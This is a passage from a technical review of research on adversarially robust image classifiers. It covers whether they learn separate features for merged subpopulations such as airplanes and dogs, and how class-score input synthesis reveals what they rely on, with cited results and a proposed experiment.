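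With balanced classes, adding a constant to the sum doesn't help. For ten clusters the limit is 17.5, which the averaging network achieves. Both training radii exceed this limit, so a network that withstands either of them has to bend its boundary around the clusters, as the staircase bends around the discs. It can do this only by responding differently to different clusters.

### When the subpopulations share a robust cue

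The bound depends on the clusters of a class having nothing in common. Suppose instead that each centre is the sum of two orthogonal parts, one that the whole class shares and one peculiar to the cluster, and that the shared part accounts for a fraction $f$ of the centre's squared length. Let all the parts be orthogonal to one another, across the two classes as well. A network with two neurons, one for each class's shared part, ignores the clusters completely. It withstands perturbations up to

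$$\sqrt{\frac{f\,d}{2}}\;\approx\;39.2\,\sqrt f \quad\text{for } d=3072,$$

however many clusters there are, while the best possible classifier still withstands 39.2. If half of the squared length is shared, the two-neuron network withstands 27.7. Even if only a quarter is shared, it withstands 19.6, more than the averaging network manages with ten unrelated clusters.

So adversarial training with perturbations of length 20 on the half-shared data could reach a low loss without any cluster features, because the shared cue already classifies nearly every perturbed input correctly. At length 35 the cue would no longer do so, and training would again favor the clusters' own parts. Whether robustness requires separate features therefore depends on how much the subpopulations share and on how large the training perturbations are compared with the distance between classes. Li and Li (2025), in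 *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, note that the usual perturbation is often much smaller than that distance.

Robustness therefore implies separate features for merged classes like airplanes and dogs, if they share no robust cue. It does not imply them for poodles and wolfhounds, because a robust dog detector can respond to fur and a muzzle and ignore the breed.

There is some evidence that robust networks rely more than ordinary ones on features that related subpopulations share. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) compares the two kinds of network on the 20 groups of CIFAR-100 when the subclasses inside the groups change between the source data and the target data. The group accuracy of a robust ResNet-18 fell from 87.94% to 82.50%, while that of an ordinary one fell from 90.93% to 80.75%, ending below the robust network's. A detector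 for one of the old subclasses should help little with a new one, so the smaller drop suggests that the robust network depended more on cues common to the group.

Classes can also share features, as automobiles and trucks share wheels. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, tracked such features through training. For a picture $x$ of class $i$, they multiplied each last-layer output $g(x)_j$ by its weight $W[i,j]$ in that class's score to get each neuron's contribution. They averaged each neuron's contribution over the attacked test pictures of each class, then, for each pair of classes, computed the cosine similarity between the two classes' lists of averages. Their summary measure is the sum of the positive cosines, which is higher when classes rely more on the same neurons.

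An 18-layer ResNet was trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The total of shared features rose until epoch 108, when the network was most robust on test images, then fell as robust test accuracy declined. This late decline is called robust overfitting because accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving. Shared features dropped more when the training perturbations were larger. When the training labels were softened with a teacher network's predictions, both the shared features and the robustness were preserved.

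Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by the penalty for using features that classes share. Wheels help to tell an automobile from a frog, but they also raise the truck score, which increases the loss when labels are hard. Late in training, the network lowers its loss further by relying on features that only one class has. If automobiles and trucks had the same label, wheels would raise only the correct score, so adversarial training would not push the network to replace them with separate detectors for automobiles and trucks.

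Their account of late training also suggests that a "specific" feature may cover only part of a class. They made heat maps of the image regions that contributed to the class score, using pictures that the network classified correctly under attack at epoch 108 but incorrectly at the end of training. At epoch 108, the score for one automobile depended on the whole car, including the wheels. At the end, it depended only on the roof. For horses, the network at the end focused on the mane, and for deer, on the antlers. Many deer have no antlers, so a network that relies on them has a feature for one part of the class and may have too little for the rest. The pictures were selected, so they illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

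### Which features adversarial training keeps

Li and Li (Binghui Li also worked on the averaging theorem) prove in a different model that adversarial training changes which features a network learns. Each input is a set of patches, and each class has a robust feature that is strong but appears in few patches and a non-robust feature that is weak but appears in many. The activation function is cubic near zero, so a feature's early growth depends on the sum of its cubed strength over the patches where it appears. In their simulation, each input had one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1, giving sums of 8 and 15. Ordinary training therefore learned the non-robust feature first, and the robust feature grew little once the non-robust one fitted the labels.

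The attacker in the simulation could change any coordinate by up to 1.2, enough to erase a non-robust patch but only to reduce a robust patch from 2 to 0.8. Early in adversarial training, the network learned the non-robust features, as in ordinary training, and reached perfect accuracy on clean inputs but zero robust accuracy. At around epoch 150 of 1,000, these features had grown strong enough for the attack to cancel them, and they stopped growing. The robust features then became dominant. Li and Li proved that this sequence occurs in two-layer convolutional networks trained with a one-step attack.

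They found a similar effect on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They made two altered versions of each dataset, one that preserved what an ordinary network represents and one that preserved what a robust network represents. Networks became better at classifying the robust version, and worse at classifying the other, during adversarial training than during ordinary training.

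The theorem doesn't show whether a network would learn several robust features per class, because each class in the proof has only one. If a class had one robust feature in every input and others in only some inputs, the common one would have the larger sum and an early advantage in training, as the common features do in Hong and colleagues' proof. Adversarial training replaces fragile features with robust ones, which can belong to a whole class or to one subpopulation.

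Sanyal and colleagues studied what adversarial training fails to fit. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 reached 99.98% accuracy on its training images and 95.25% on test images. With adversarial training, these fell to 97.23% and 92.77% at a perturbation length of 0.25, and to 86.03% and 81.62% at a length of 1. The researchers suspected that part of the drop came from rare subpopulations, such as an unusual kind of cat with only a few examples.

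Sanyal and colleagues placed circles of different sizes in the plane, gave each circle one of two labels, and trained networks on points from them. Ordinary training classified every circle correctly, but with very thin margins around many of them. Adversarial training gave wide margins around the large circles but did not fit the small ones. On CIFAR-10 they used self-influence, which measures how much less likely a network is to classify a training picture correctly if it has not trained on that picture. A high value means that few other pictures in the class resemble it. The pictures that only the ordinary network fitted had higher self-influence than their class as a whole. The researchers also found, by hand, pairs of very similar training and test pictures that the ordinary network classified correctly and the adversarially trained network misclassified.

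They also trained networks on MNIST with random labels on 15% of the images, and they draw a stronger conclusion than the results support. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one missed 997, of which 994 were random. But MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 had random labels, and the robust network still fitted most of them. Adversarial training makes a network less likely to fit isolated examples, but at the usual settings the network still memorises many of them.

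The circles are the most informative case for whether a classifier learns separate features. The training method that bent the boundary around equally common discs did not bend it around the small circles. A robust classifier may have a good feature for a common subpopulation and none for a rare one.

### Fewer features or cleaner ones

Other experiments measure superposition, in which features share too few dimensions and overlap, so raising one also raises the others a little. If twenty features each overlap a target by 0.2, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the target by 0.4, although each one alone adds only 0.02. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that a small network became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition set in, and that its vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Similarly, toy classifiers withstand attacks well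 when they have a dimension for every class and become steadily more fragile as more classes share each dimension.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether the effect also holds in reverse. Their toy network compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tried to reconstruct them. It represented more features when fewer were active at a time. They trained 30 such networks at different levels of sparsity, both normally and on an even mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with attacks of 10% of the input's length. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the networks they compared in detail, it halved the average overlap between features.

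No one can count the true features of a large network, so Gorton and Lewis used a proxy for ImageNet. They took existing ResNet-18s, one trained normally and three trained against perturbations of increasing size, and trained sparse autoencoders on each. These autoencoders approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. With the same number of directions allowed per input, they reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also activated more directions. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active directions rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a strong multi-step attack.

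The better reconstruction could also come from a loss of detail, since a less detailed representation is easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for it other than reduced superposition. If a robust network gave every dog the same activations, whatever its breed, a few directions would describe those activations perfectly. The proxy would then indicate less superposition, even though the breed features had disappeared rather than become cleaner.

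In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) shows that adversarial training can remove features from the toy network. He made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tried, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels. The result is less surprising given that, when a tenth of the features are active, the attack has a length of about 0.9 and an active weak feature has a value of about 0.19. The attacker can overwhelm such a feature, and the network gains little by reconstructing it.

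He also ran the experiment with 100 features of equal strength. Adversarial training again dropped more of them than ordinary training did, and the dropped features tended to overlap more harmfully with the others. No feature in that data was fragile by design, so the network dropped some merely because there were too many. Features that represent subpopulations could be dropped for the same reason. But the task was to reconstruct every feature, without labels, and which features a classifier keeps could depend on quite different factors.

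Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also add features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and computed each direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Four directions with equal shares give $F=4$, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

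Bereska and colleagues varied the number of classes, the difficulty of the images and the width of the networks. In two-class tasks, adversarial training increased the number of features by up to a factor of two. In ten-class tasks, it reduced the number by up to 60%, mostly in early layers. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features in every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features and the deep layers gained up to four times as many, unless the network was narrow. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network adds defensive features when it has spare capacity and prunes features when it doesn't. This could explain why their results differ from those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18s had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, although the two papers also use different measures.

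A network needs spare capacity to represent an "or", so one would most expect adversarial training to produce a feature for each subpopulation in a wide network with only two labels. The feature count does rise there, but it doesn't identify what the new features respond to. They could be subpopulation detectors or several copies of one class detector that respond to different parts of a picture. A rare subpopulation's feature would also barely change the count, as the example with 1% shares shows. A falling count is just as ambiguous, because the lost features might have been fragile textures that the whole class shares or the only features that distinguished one breed from another.

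### The missing test on photographs

No published study seems to have trained a deep network adversarially on merged photograph classes and then looked for the original classes among its features. The synthetic experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest, but its clusters have no shared cue. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) trains one network robustly on coarse labels and further networks on the fine classes within each coarse class. The coarse network would be a suitable one to inspect, but the method is meant to make predictions robust, and it uses the other networks for the fine distinctions.

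The test could mostly use existing methods. A researcher could train ResNets on the five merged CIFAR-10 pairs of Yang and colleagues, with and without adversarial training, and set individual neurons to zero to see whether any of them removes the class score for dogs but not for airplanes. Repeating this with natural groups, such as cats and dogs under one label, would show whether a shared cue makes the separation disappear. The size of the training perturbation should also matter, since in the cluster model a shared cue is enough for small perturbations but not for large ones. Until someone runs this test, most of the evidence on robust classifiers of photographs comes from images synthesised by raising a class score.

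## Inputs synthesised from a robust classifier's class score

In input synthesis, the researcher keeps the classifier's weights fixed and changes a picture's pixels step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. If that class merges airplanes and dogs, the finished pictures show what raises its score, so they are relevant to the third meaning of "separate", whether the decision depends on dedicated features. In the idle network, for example, the dog neuron has zero weight in the score, so it would not affect the pictures.

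### Why some classifiers give noise

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, altered ImageNet photographs to raise a classifier's score for a different class, letting each picture change by a Euclidean distance of up to 40 (with pixel values between 0 and 1). The photographs came to resemble the target class when the network was adversarially trained, but only became grainier when it was an ordinary one. Randomized smoothing, a defence that averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input, also produced the resemblance. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. Because the two defences work quite differently, the property probably comes from robustness itself and not from something specific to adversarial training.

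Gradient ascent would produce the grain if ordinary classifiers rely on faint patterns spread over many pixels. Such patterns raise the score a lot for a small change in the picture, so gradient ascent adds them first.

The gradient of an ordinary classifier's score is also partly arbitrary. The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same function of the picture to every score would change each score's gradient but no prediction. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 demonstration by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of standard classifiers can change arbitrarily without affecting loss or accuracy. The 2026 paper argues that robust classifiers resist this because the attacks used in training follow the gradient. But that argument covers only the gradient of the loss and not that of a single class score, because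 a function added to every score cancels out of the loss on attacked pictures just as it does on clean ones.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. Photographs occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. Some small changes move a picture along the surface (the dog turns its head a little) and others push it off (the picture gets grainy). For a classifier output $f$ and very small random noise $u$, they proved in effect that

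$$\frac{\lVert\nabla f-\nabla^{\text{on}}f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}=\frac{\mathbb E\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb E\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2},$$

where $\nabla^{\text{on}}f$ is the part of the gradient that lies along the surface and $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the noise that points off it. A classifier that barely reacts to off-surface noise therefore has a gradient that stays close to the surface, and a step along it leads to another plausible picture.

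Srinivas and colleagues then trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to be robust to different degrees. Moderate training made the networks less sensitive to changes off the surface and left their sensitivity along it about the same. Stronger training reduced both, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients looked most like a generative model's after moderate training. Srinivas and colleagues have not proved that robust training must work this way, but the link between robustness and aligned gradients seems to run in both directions. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that this made them more robust.

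Robustness doesn't guarantee recognisable pictures, however. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) took 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers of varying robustness and, for each, altered uniform random noise until the classifier gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. An ordinary network and one with 43% accuracy under attack both gave noise for every class. Only the most robust networks gave recognisable pictures, and only for a few classes, such as horses, dogs and deer for a network with 71% accuracy under attack. Salvatore and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier accepts far too many inputs. The inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 10. For the most robust networks, the figure was still about 250.

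### The procedure and its seeds

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned aligned gradients into a method for making pictures. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially and then, for each picture of class $y$, did the following:

1. They fitted a Gaussian to the training pictures of the class, using the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the pixel values.
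2. They drew a random seed $x_0$ from $\mathcal N(\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$. A seed of this kind is a blurry field of colours typical of the class.
3. They changed the picture by a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss for label $y$. If this took it further than $\varepsilon$ from the seed, they moved it back to that distance.
4. They repeated the third step 60 times and kept the result.

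The result approximately solves

$$x=\arg\min_{\lVert x'-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(x',y),\qquad x_0\sim\mathcal N(\mu_y,\Sigma_y).$$

The CIFAR-10 syntheses used $\varepsilon=30$, which is 60 times the size of the perturbations in training, and the ImageNet syntheses used $\varepsilon=40$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a change of length 30 can move each of them by about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to replace the seed altogether. An ImageNet picture at the resolution used has 150,528 values, so a change of length 40 moves them by only about 0.10 (root mean square). The broad layout and colours of an ImageNet synthesis therefore come largely from its seed.

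Santurkar and colleagues scored the synthesised pictures in two ways. The Inception Score rises when a standard image classifier labels each picture confidently and the set covers many labels. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the standard classifier's representations of synthetic and real pictures, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier's pictures reached an Inception Score of 7.5, compared with 9.22 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. On ImageNet, they reached 259 to BigGAN's 233, although the robust classifier's accuracy was only 45%. Their ImageNet FID was much worse than BigGAN's, 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks, so the standard classifier may be overconfident about them. The same problem would affect any experiment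 that uses a second classifier to sort synthesised pictures by kind.

Raising a class score is deterministic, so all the variety among the pictures of a class comes from the seeds. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, measured how much the choice of seed matters by running one robust CIFAR-10 classifier from three kinds of starting point:

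| Seed | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.82 | 357.2 |
| Gaussian fitted to the class | 7.18 | 65.0 |
| Random mix of the class's principal components | 7.66 | 97.4 |

Principal components are the main directions in which the pictures of a class vary. The classifier produced saturated colours with no object shapes when it started from random noise. A follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025), reports a trade-off between picture quality and variety in robust classifiers. The paper improves both by computing the principal components locally within each class and choosing more carefully when to stop generating. Better seeds improve the pictures but make them harder to use as evidence about the classifier. If a seed already looks vaguely like an airplane, an airplane in the final picture may come more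 from the seed than from the classifier.

Synthesised images can also reveal that a classifier relies on something other than the object. Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, limiting how much the attacks could change each pixel. They then tried to turn zebras into horses by raising the horse score, but the resulting images did not look like horses, apparently because the network associated "horse" with blue sky.

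### Reading a class score as an energy

Another line of work explains the pictures by treating the classifier as a model of what its inputs look like. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that the class scores $f_y(x)$ of any classifier can define a probability distribution over pictures and labels together:

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad E(x,y)=-f_y(x).$$

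$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $E$ is the energy, which is low where the probability is high. Changing an image to raise its class score is then the same as making it more probable under the model's distribution for that class. Ordinary training only makes the predicted labels accurate, so nothing makes this distribution resemble that of real photographs.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, argue that adversarial training makes the energy low and flat around the training images as a by-product. Over many rounds, the attack finds points near real photographs where the energy for the correct label is high, and the weight updates lower the energy there. In an ordinary classifier, the energy around a photograph is steep and the low region lies off to one side, so descending the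 energy from the photograph tends to end far from any realistic image.

If this explanation is right, random noise should also reach points of high energy, though less efficiently than an attack. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on pictures altered by random noise rather than by attacks. Classifiers trained with strong noise produced recognisable cars, birds and ships, but with noise a third as strong, the shapes were hard to make out. The researchers also designed a training method that targets the energy $E(x,y)$ directly, which raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 7.50 to 8.80. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) develops a related account that also covers training without labels.

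Mirza and colleagues (2024) found that a less robust classifier can produce better images. Using the same synthesis method, they compared an early adversarially trained network, which had 49% accuracy under attack, with a much newer one that had 71%. The early network's images scored better on both Inception Score and FID.

The energy reading has a consequence for merged classes. Suppose that the score of the airplane-and-dog class matched the true distribution of its pictures, half of them airplanes and half dogs. The direction of steepest ascent would then be

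$$\nabla\log p(x\mid\text{merged})=\pi_{\text{air}}(x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid\text{airplane})+\pi_{\text{dog}}(x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid\text{dog}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{dog}}(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a dog, given that it is one or the other. From a seed that looks more like a dog, nearly all the weight falls on the dog term, so the ascent produces a dog. A seed that looks more like an airplane produces an airplane.

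Adversarial training doesn't ensure such a match, however. It lowers the energy near real photographs but doesn't directly raise it between airplanes and dogs, because no training picture lies there and the training perturbations are much too small to reach that far. If the energy there is also low, the ascent can end at a mixture of the two. Zhu and colleagues' contour maps cover only the neighbourhood of a single picture, so they can't show whether this happens.

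### What the method should show in the two networks

The cluster model gives a more definite answer, because its networks are simple enough to differentiate by hand. In that model, the centres are orthogonal and each has length $\sqrt d$. Take an input for which the negative neurons are off. The averaging network, which gradient descent learned in the proof by Li and colleagues, has the gradient

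$$\nabla f_{\text{FA}}(x)=\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j,$$

and the network with one thresholded neuron per cluster has

$$\nabla f_{\text{FD}}(x)=\sum_{j\in J_+:\ \langle\mu_j,x\rangle>d/2}\mu_j.$$

In the averaging network, as long as the positive neuron is on, the gradient is the sum of all the positive centres regardless of the seed, so each step adds equal amounts of every kind. In the thresholded network, the gradient contains only the centres whose neurons the seed has activated, so the seed determines which kind grows.

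Let the positive class consist of two clusters, airplanes and dogs, and take a seed that contains 0.7 of the airplane centre and 0.3 of the dog centre. Then raise the score until the input has moved by twice the length of a centre:

| Network | Airplane and dog amounts at the end | Airplane share (70% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2.11 and 1.71 | 55% |
| One neuron per kind, with thresholds | 2.70 and 0.30 | 90% |
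| One neuron per kind, no thresholds | 2.11 and 1.71 | 55% |

A blended picture does not prove that a network averages. In the last row, without thresholds, the seed activates both dedicated neurons and the picture becomes a blend, as it does in the averaging network. Thresholds don't rule out blends either, since a seed that contains 0.6 of each centre would activate both neurons. A steeper activation can substitute for a threshold. In the pReLU networks with exponent 3, each neuron's contribution to the input gradient is proportional to the square of its response, so from the last row's seed the airplane neuron's contribution would be more than five times the dog neuron's.

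Santurkar and colleagues draw their seeds from a Gaussian fitted to the whole class. For this two-cluster class, the seeds have the form $c\,\mu_{\text{air}}+(1-c)\,\mu_{\text{dog}}$ plus noise, where $c$ is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so about half of them lean towards airplanes before the ascent begins. The averaging network dilutes that lean but never reverses it. Sorting the finished pictures by which kind they resemble more would therefore give about half airplanes and half dogs for either network. The networks differ in whether the seed's lean grows or shrinks during the ascent.

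With more subpopulations, fitted seeds work less well even in the thresholded network. For five equally common clusters, about 57% of the seeds activate exactly one neuron and produce an input of a single kind. About 28% activate two or more and produce blends of kinds. The rest activate none, so the gradient is zero and the ascent never starts. Pure random noise would almost never activate a neuron, because its weighted sum with a centre is typically about 55 when $d=3072$, far below the threshold of 1,536.

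Trained networks are less clear-cut than this. Their thresholds need not be halfway, and Salvatore and colleagues found that ascent from noise does raise the score in practice. But the calculation shows that the outcome depends jointly on the seed and the classifier, so an experiment has to vary both.

### The dogs of Restricted ImageNet

Santurkar and colleagues also trained a robust classifier on Restricted ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, because robust training on the full dataset is difficult and computationally demanding. The "dog" class pools 118 ImageNet classes, among them the chow, the Airedale and the Afghan hound, and the network never receives a breed label. "Bird" pools 21 classes and "frog" only 3. Dogs account for 58% of the 203 ImageNet classes included, an imbalance that Harrington and Deza (2022) mention as a drawback of the dataset in *Finding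 Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*.

Santurkar and colleagues show several syntheses for each of a few of these classes and call their results diverse and realistic. They don't sort the dogs by breed or count the breeds, and they report the Inception Score only for CIFAR-10 and for the full ImageNet, where every breed has its own label. So the published pictures aren't enough to tell whether the classifier learned separate features for subpopulations. Differences between the dogs in a row are weak evidence of breed features, because at this picture size much of the colour and layout comes from the seed.

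In the cluster model, if the 118 kinds had nothing in common, fewer than one fitted seed in 100,000 would contain enough of any one centre to activate its thresholded neuron. Real breeds do share robust cues, so a likely result is a generic dog in the colours of its seed. That would fit either a shared detector or an average over breed-specific patterns. Clear breeds in the syntheses would be strong evidence for separate features, since the label gives no obvious reason for the details of an Airedale to appear.

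Someone could check this by using an ordinary 1,000-class ImageNet classifier to sort the synthesised pictures by breed. Even if all 118 breeds were equally likely, it would take about 630 pictures on average to see each breed at least once.

Harrington and Deza used the same kind of network, but they changed random noise to match a photograph's second-to-last-layer representation rather than to raise a class score. With an ordinary network, the result looked nothing like the photograph, but with the robust one it kept much of the photograph's structure, with texture-like distortions, and people had trouble telling the two apart in their peripheral vision. The robust representation evidently holds much more than one of nine labels, so it is plausible that breeds are separable in it. However, Harrington and Deza did not test for breeds, and a matched representation doesn't show which of its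 features the "dog" score uses.

### An illustrative test on airplanes and dogs

A class whose two kinds have little in common is a better place to look for separate features. The test below is a hypothetical example of using the method on the airplane-and-dog class.

1. Train a network adversarially on the five merged CIFAR-10 pairs of Yang and colleagues.
2. Draw 1,000 seeds from a Gaussian fitted to the airplane-and-dog class.
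3. Draw another 1,000 neutral seeds from a Gaussian fitted to the eight CIFAR-10 classes that are neither airplanes nor dogs.
4. Use an independent classifier to measure how much each seed resembles an airplane and how much it resembles a dog.
5. Raise the merged class's score from every seed, and measure the finished pictures in the same way.

The independent classifier should make separate yes-or-no predictions for "airplane" and "dog", so that a blended image can count as both. It should also be robust and have a different architecture from the network under test, because the synthesised images may act as adversarial examples. People should check a random sample of its predictions.

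Neutral seeds are the important control. Class-fitted seeds already lean towards airplanes or dogs, as described above, so variety in the results may come only from the seeds. Neutral seeds are not perfectly neutral (a cat-like seed probably leans towards dogs), so the test measures their lean before the ascent.

| What the merged score depends on | Class-fitted seeds | Neutral seeds |
|---|---|---|
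| An averaged template | Airplane and dog patterns both grow, and each seed's lean weakens | Much the same blend from every seed |
| Separate detectors, only one active at a time | Each seed's lean strengthens, giving about half airplanes and half dogs | Airplanes from some seeds and dogs from others, or no clear object where neither detector responds |
| Separate detectors that respond together | Blends | Blends |
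| A cue that both kinds share | The cue, without a clear airplane or dog | The same cue |

If synthesis produced clean airplanes from some neutral seeds and clean dogs from others, that would be good evidence that the class score contains an "or", meaning that either an airplane or a dog is enough for a high score. It would not show that single neurons are dedicated to each kind. Images that blend the two would be more ambiguous, because they fit both averaging and separate detectors that respond together. Setting neurons to zero could help tell these two explanations apart.

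Even if every seed gave a dog, the network might still have an airplane detector, because dogs may be easier to synthesise. Salvatore and colleagues got recognisable dogs but mostly noise for other classes. To help check this, the researcher could train a second network adversarially on all ten CIFAR-10 labels and raise its airplane score alone, its dog score alone, and the sum of the two. The first two runs would show whether the method can produce each kind at all, and the third would show what a blend looks like. If the airplane run gave only noise, a lack of airplanes in the main experiment would be weak evidence that the network has no airplane detector.

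The degree of robustness also affects the synthesised images. Kaur and colleagues found that heavily smoothed networks tended to produce a single coherent object, while lightly smoothed ones scattered its features across the image. Even the better images could lack overall coherence, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes. Similarly, a network that recognises dogs and airplanes anywhere in an image could raise its score by adding a dog in one corner and an airplane in another. The independent classifier would count both, but a complete dog beside a complete airplane suggests two detectors that respond in different places, whereas an averaged template should superimpose the two patterns. Repeating the test with several sizes of training perturbation would show whether the blends disappear as robustness increases.

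## Synthesis methods that look for several kinds of example in one class

The seed images in the airplane-and-dog test are only blurs of colour, and gradient ascent may erase the differences between them. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues found that synthesis for a single neuron usually produced the same picture, whichever random image it started from. The picture can therefore leave out most of the variety that the neuron responds to.

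Later methods get more variety than plain ascent by adding chosen starting pictures, a different target for each picture, or an image prior, which is anything that pushes the result towards natural-looking pictures. The variety could come from these additions rather than from the network, in which case the pictures would be weak evidence about the network.

### Starting from clusters of real photographs

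Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, gave the name "facets" to the different kinds of input that activate one neuron. They worked with a version of AlexNet, an early image network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To find the facets of a class such as "bell pepper", they did the following:

1. They took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and computed the last-layer representation of each, a list of 4,096 numbers.
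2. They compressed each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE.
3. They divided the resulting points into ten clusters with k-means.
4. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel.
5. They raised the class score from each of the ten blurry averages, smoothing the picture along the way to suppress grain.

The bell pepper pictures included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", the method generated rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park.

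The variety among the synthesized pictures could in principle come entirely from the starting pictures. If a network had learned only one averaged template for a class, gradient ascent would add the same pattern to every start, so ten starts would still give ten different pictures. A pepper detector that ignores colour would likewise turn a reddish average image into a red pepper and a greenish one into a green pepper. The researchers also set the number of facets by hand, so that number is not a finding.

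Nguyen and colleagues also blended two photographs from different clusters of one class in varying proportions and started ascent from each blend. With a single template, a blended start would give a blended result. The ostrich series instead gave either large ostrich heads against a blue sky or distant ostriches on a grassy plain, and the fishing reel series also tended to give one kind or the other. A score with a separate peak for each kind would behave this way, as in the network with one thresholded neuron per cluster. However, the smoothing may contribute, and the paper shows only a few series and doesn't count how often blends occur.

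Gradient ascent that started from images of stuffed or cut-open peppers produced a whole pepper instead. Nguyen and colleagues offer three explanations. Stuffed and whole peppers may share so much skin and colour that the starting image has too little influence on the result. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with the class. Or whole peppers may be so common in training that ascent leads to them from most starting points. A missing facet could therefore mean that the network has no feature for it, or only that ascent doesn't reach it. The failure does show that a starting image can't guarantee a result of its own kind. Some hidden-layer neurons also gave the same picture from very different starting images, such as a yellow dog from both a white photocopier and a truck.

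Images synthesized to activate one hidden neuron, two layers before the output, looked like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks. Perhaps the clusters mixed subjects, and more clusters would have separated the four. Or perhaps the neuron responds to anything underwater, a feature many classes could use. Two other techniques, which trace a neuron's response back to the pixels behind it, did not settle the question. The results are consistent with the neuron detecting a shared cue such as blue water, an average of the four subjects, or any one of them.

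### One starting picture and a different target each time

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) started every synthesis from the same plain grey image and changed only the target, so the starting image could not cause differences between the results. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, because gradient ascent on an ordinary network would have produced noise.

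To get the targets, they split up the class score. Let $\phi(x)$ be the last-layer representation of a picture and $w_k$ the weights of class $k$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives $\psi_k(x)$, which holds each neuron's contribution to the score. They then ran principal component analysis on these contributions, using only the training pictures of class $k$. This gives orthogonal directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, ordered by how much the pictures of the class vary along them. Component $l$ contributes

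$$\alpha_l(x)=\langle \mathbf 1,v_l\rangle\,\big\langle \psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k,\;v_l\big\rangle$$

to the class score, where $\bar\psi_k$ is the class mean and $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. The class score is the sum of all the $\alpha_l$ plus a constant. For each component, they synthesised the picture

$$z_l=g+\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le 30}\alpha_l(g+\delta),$$

where $g$ is the grey image. The limit of 30 keeps the activations from growing far beyond what photographs produce.

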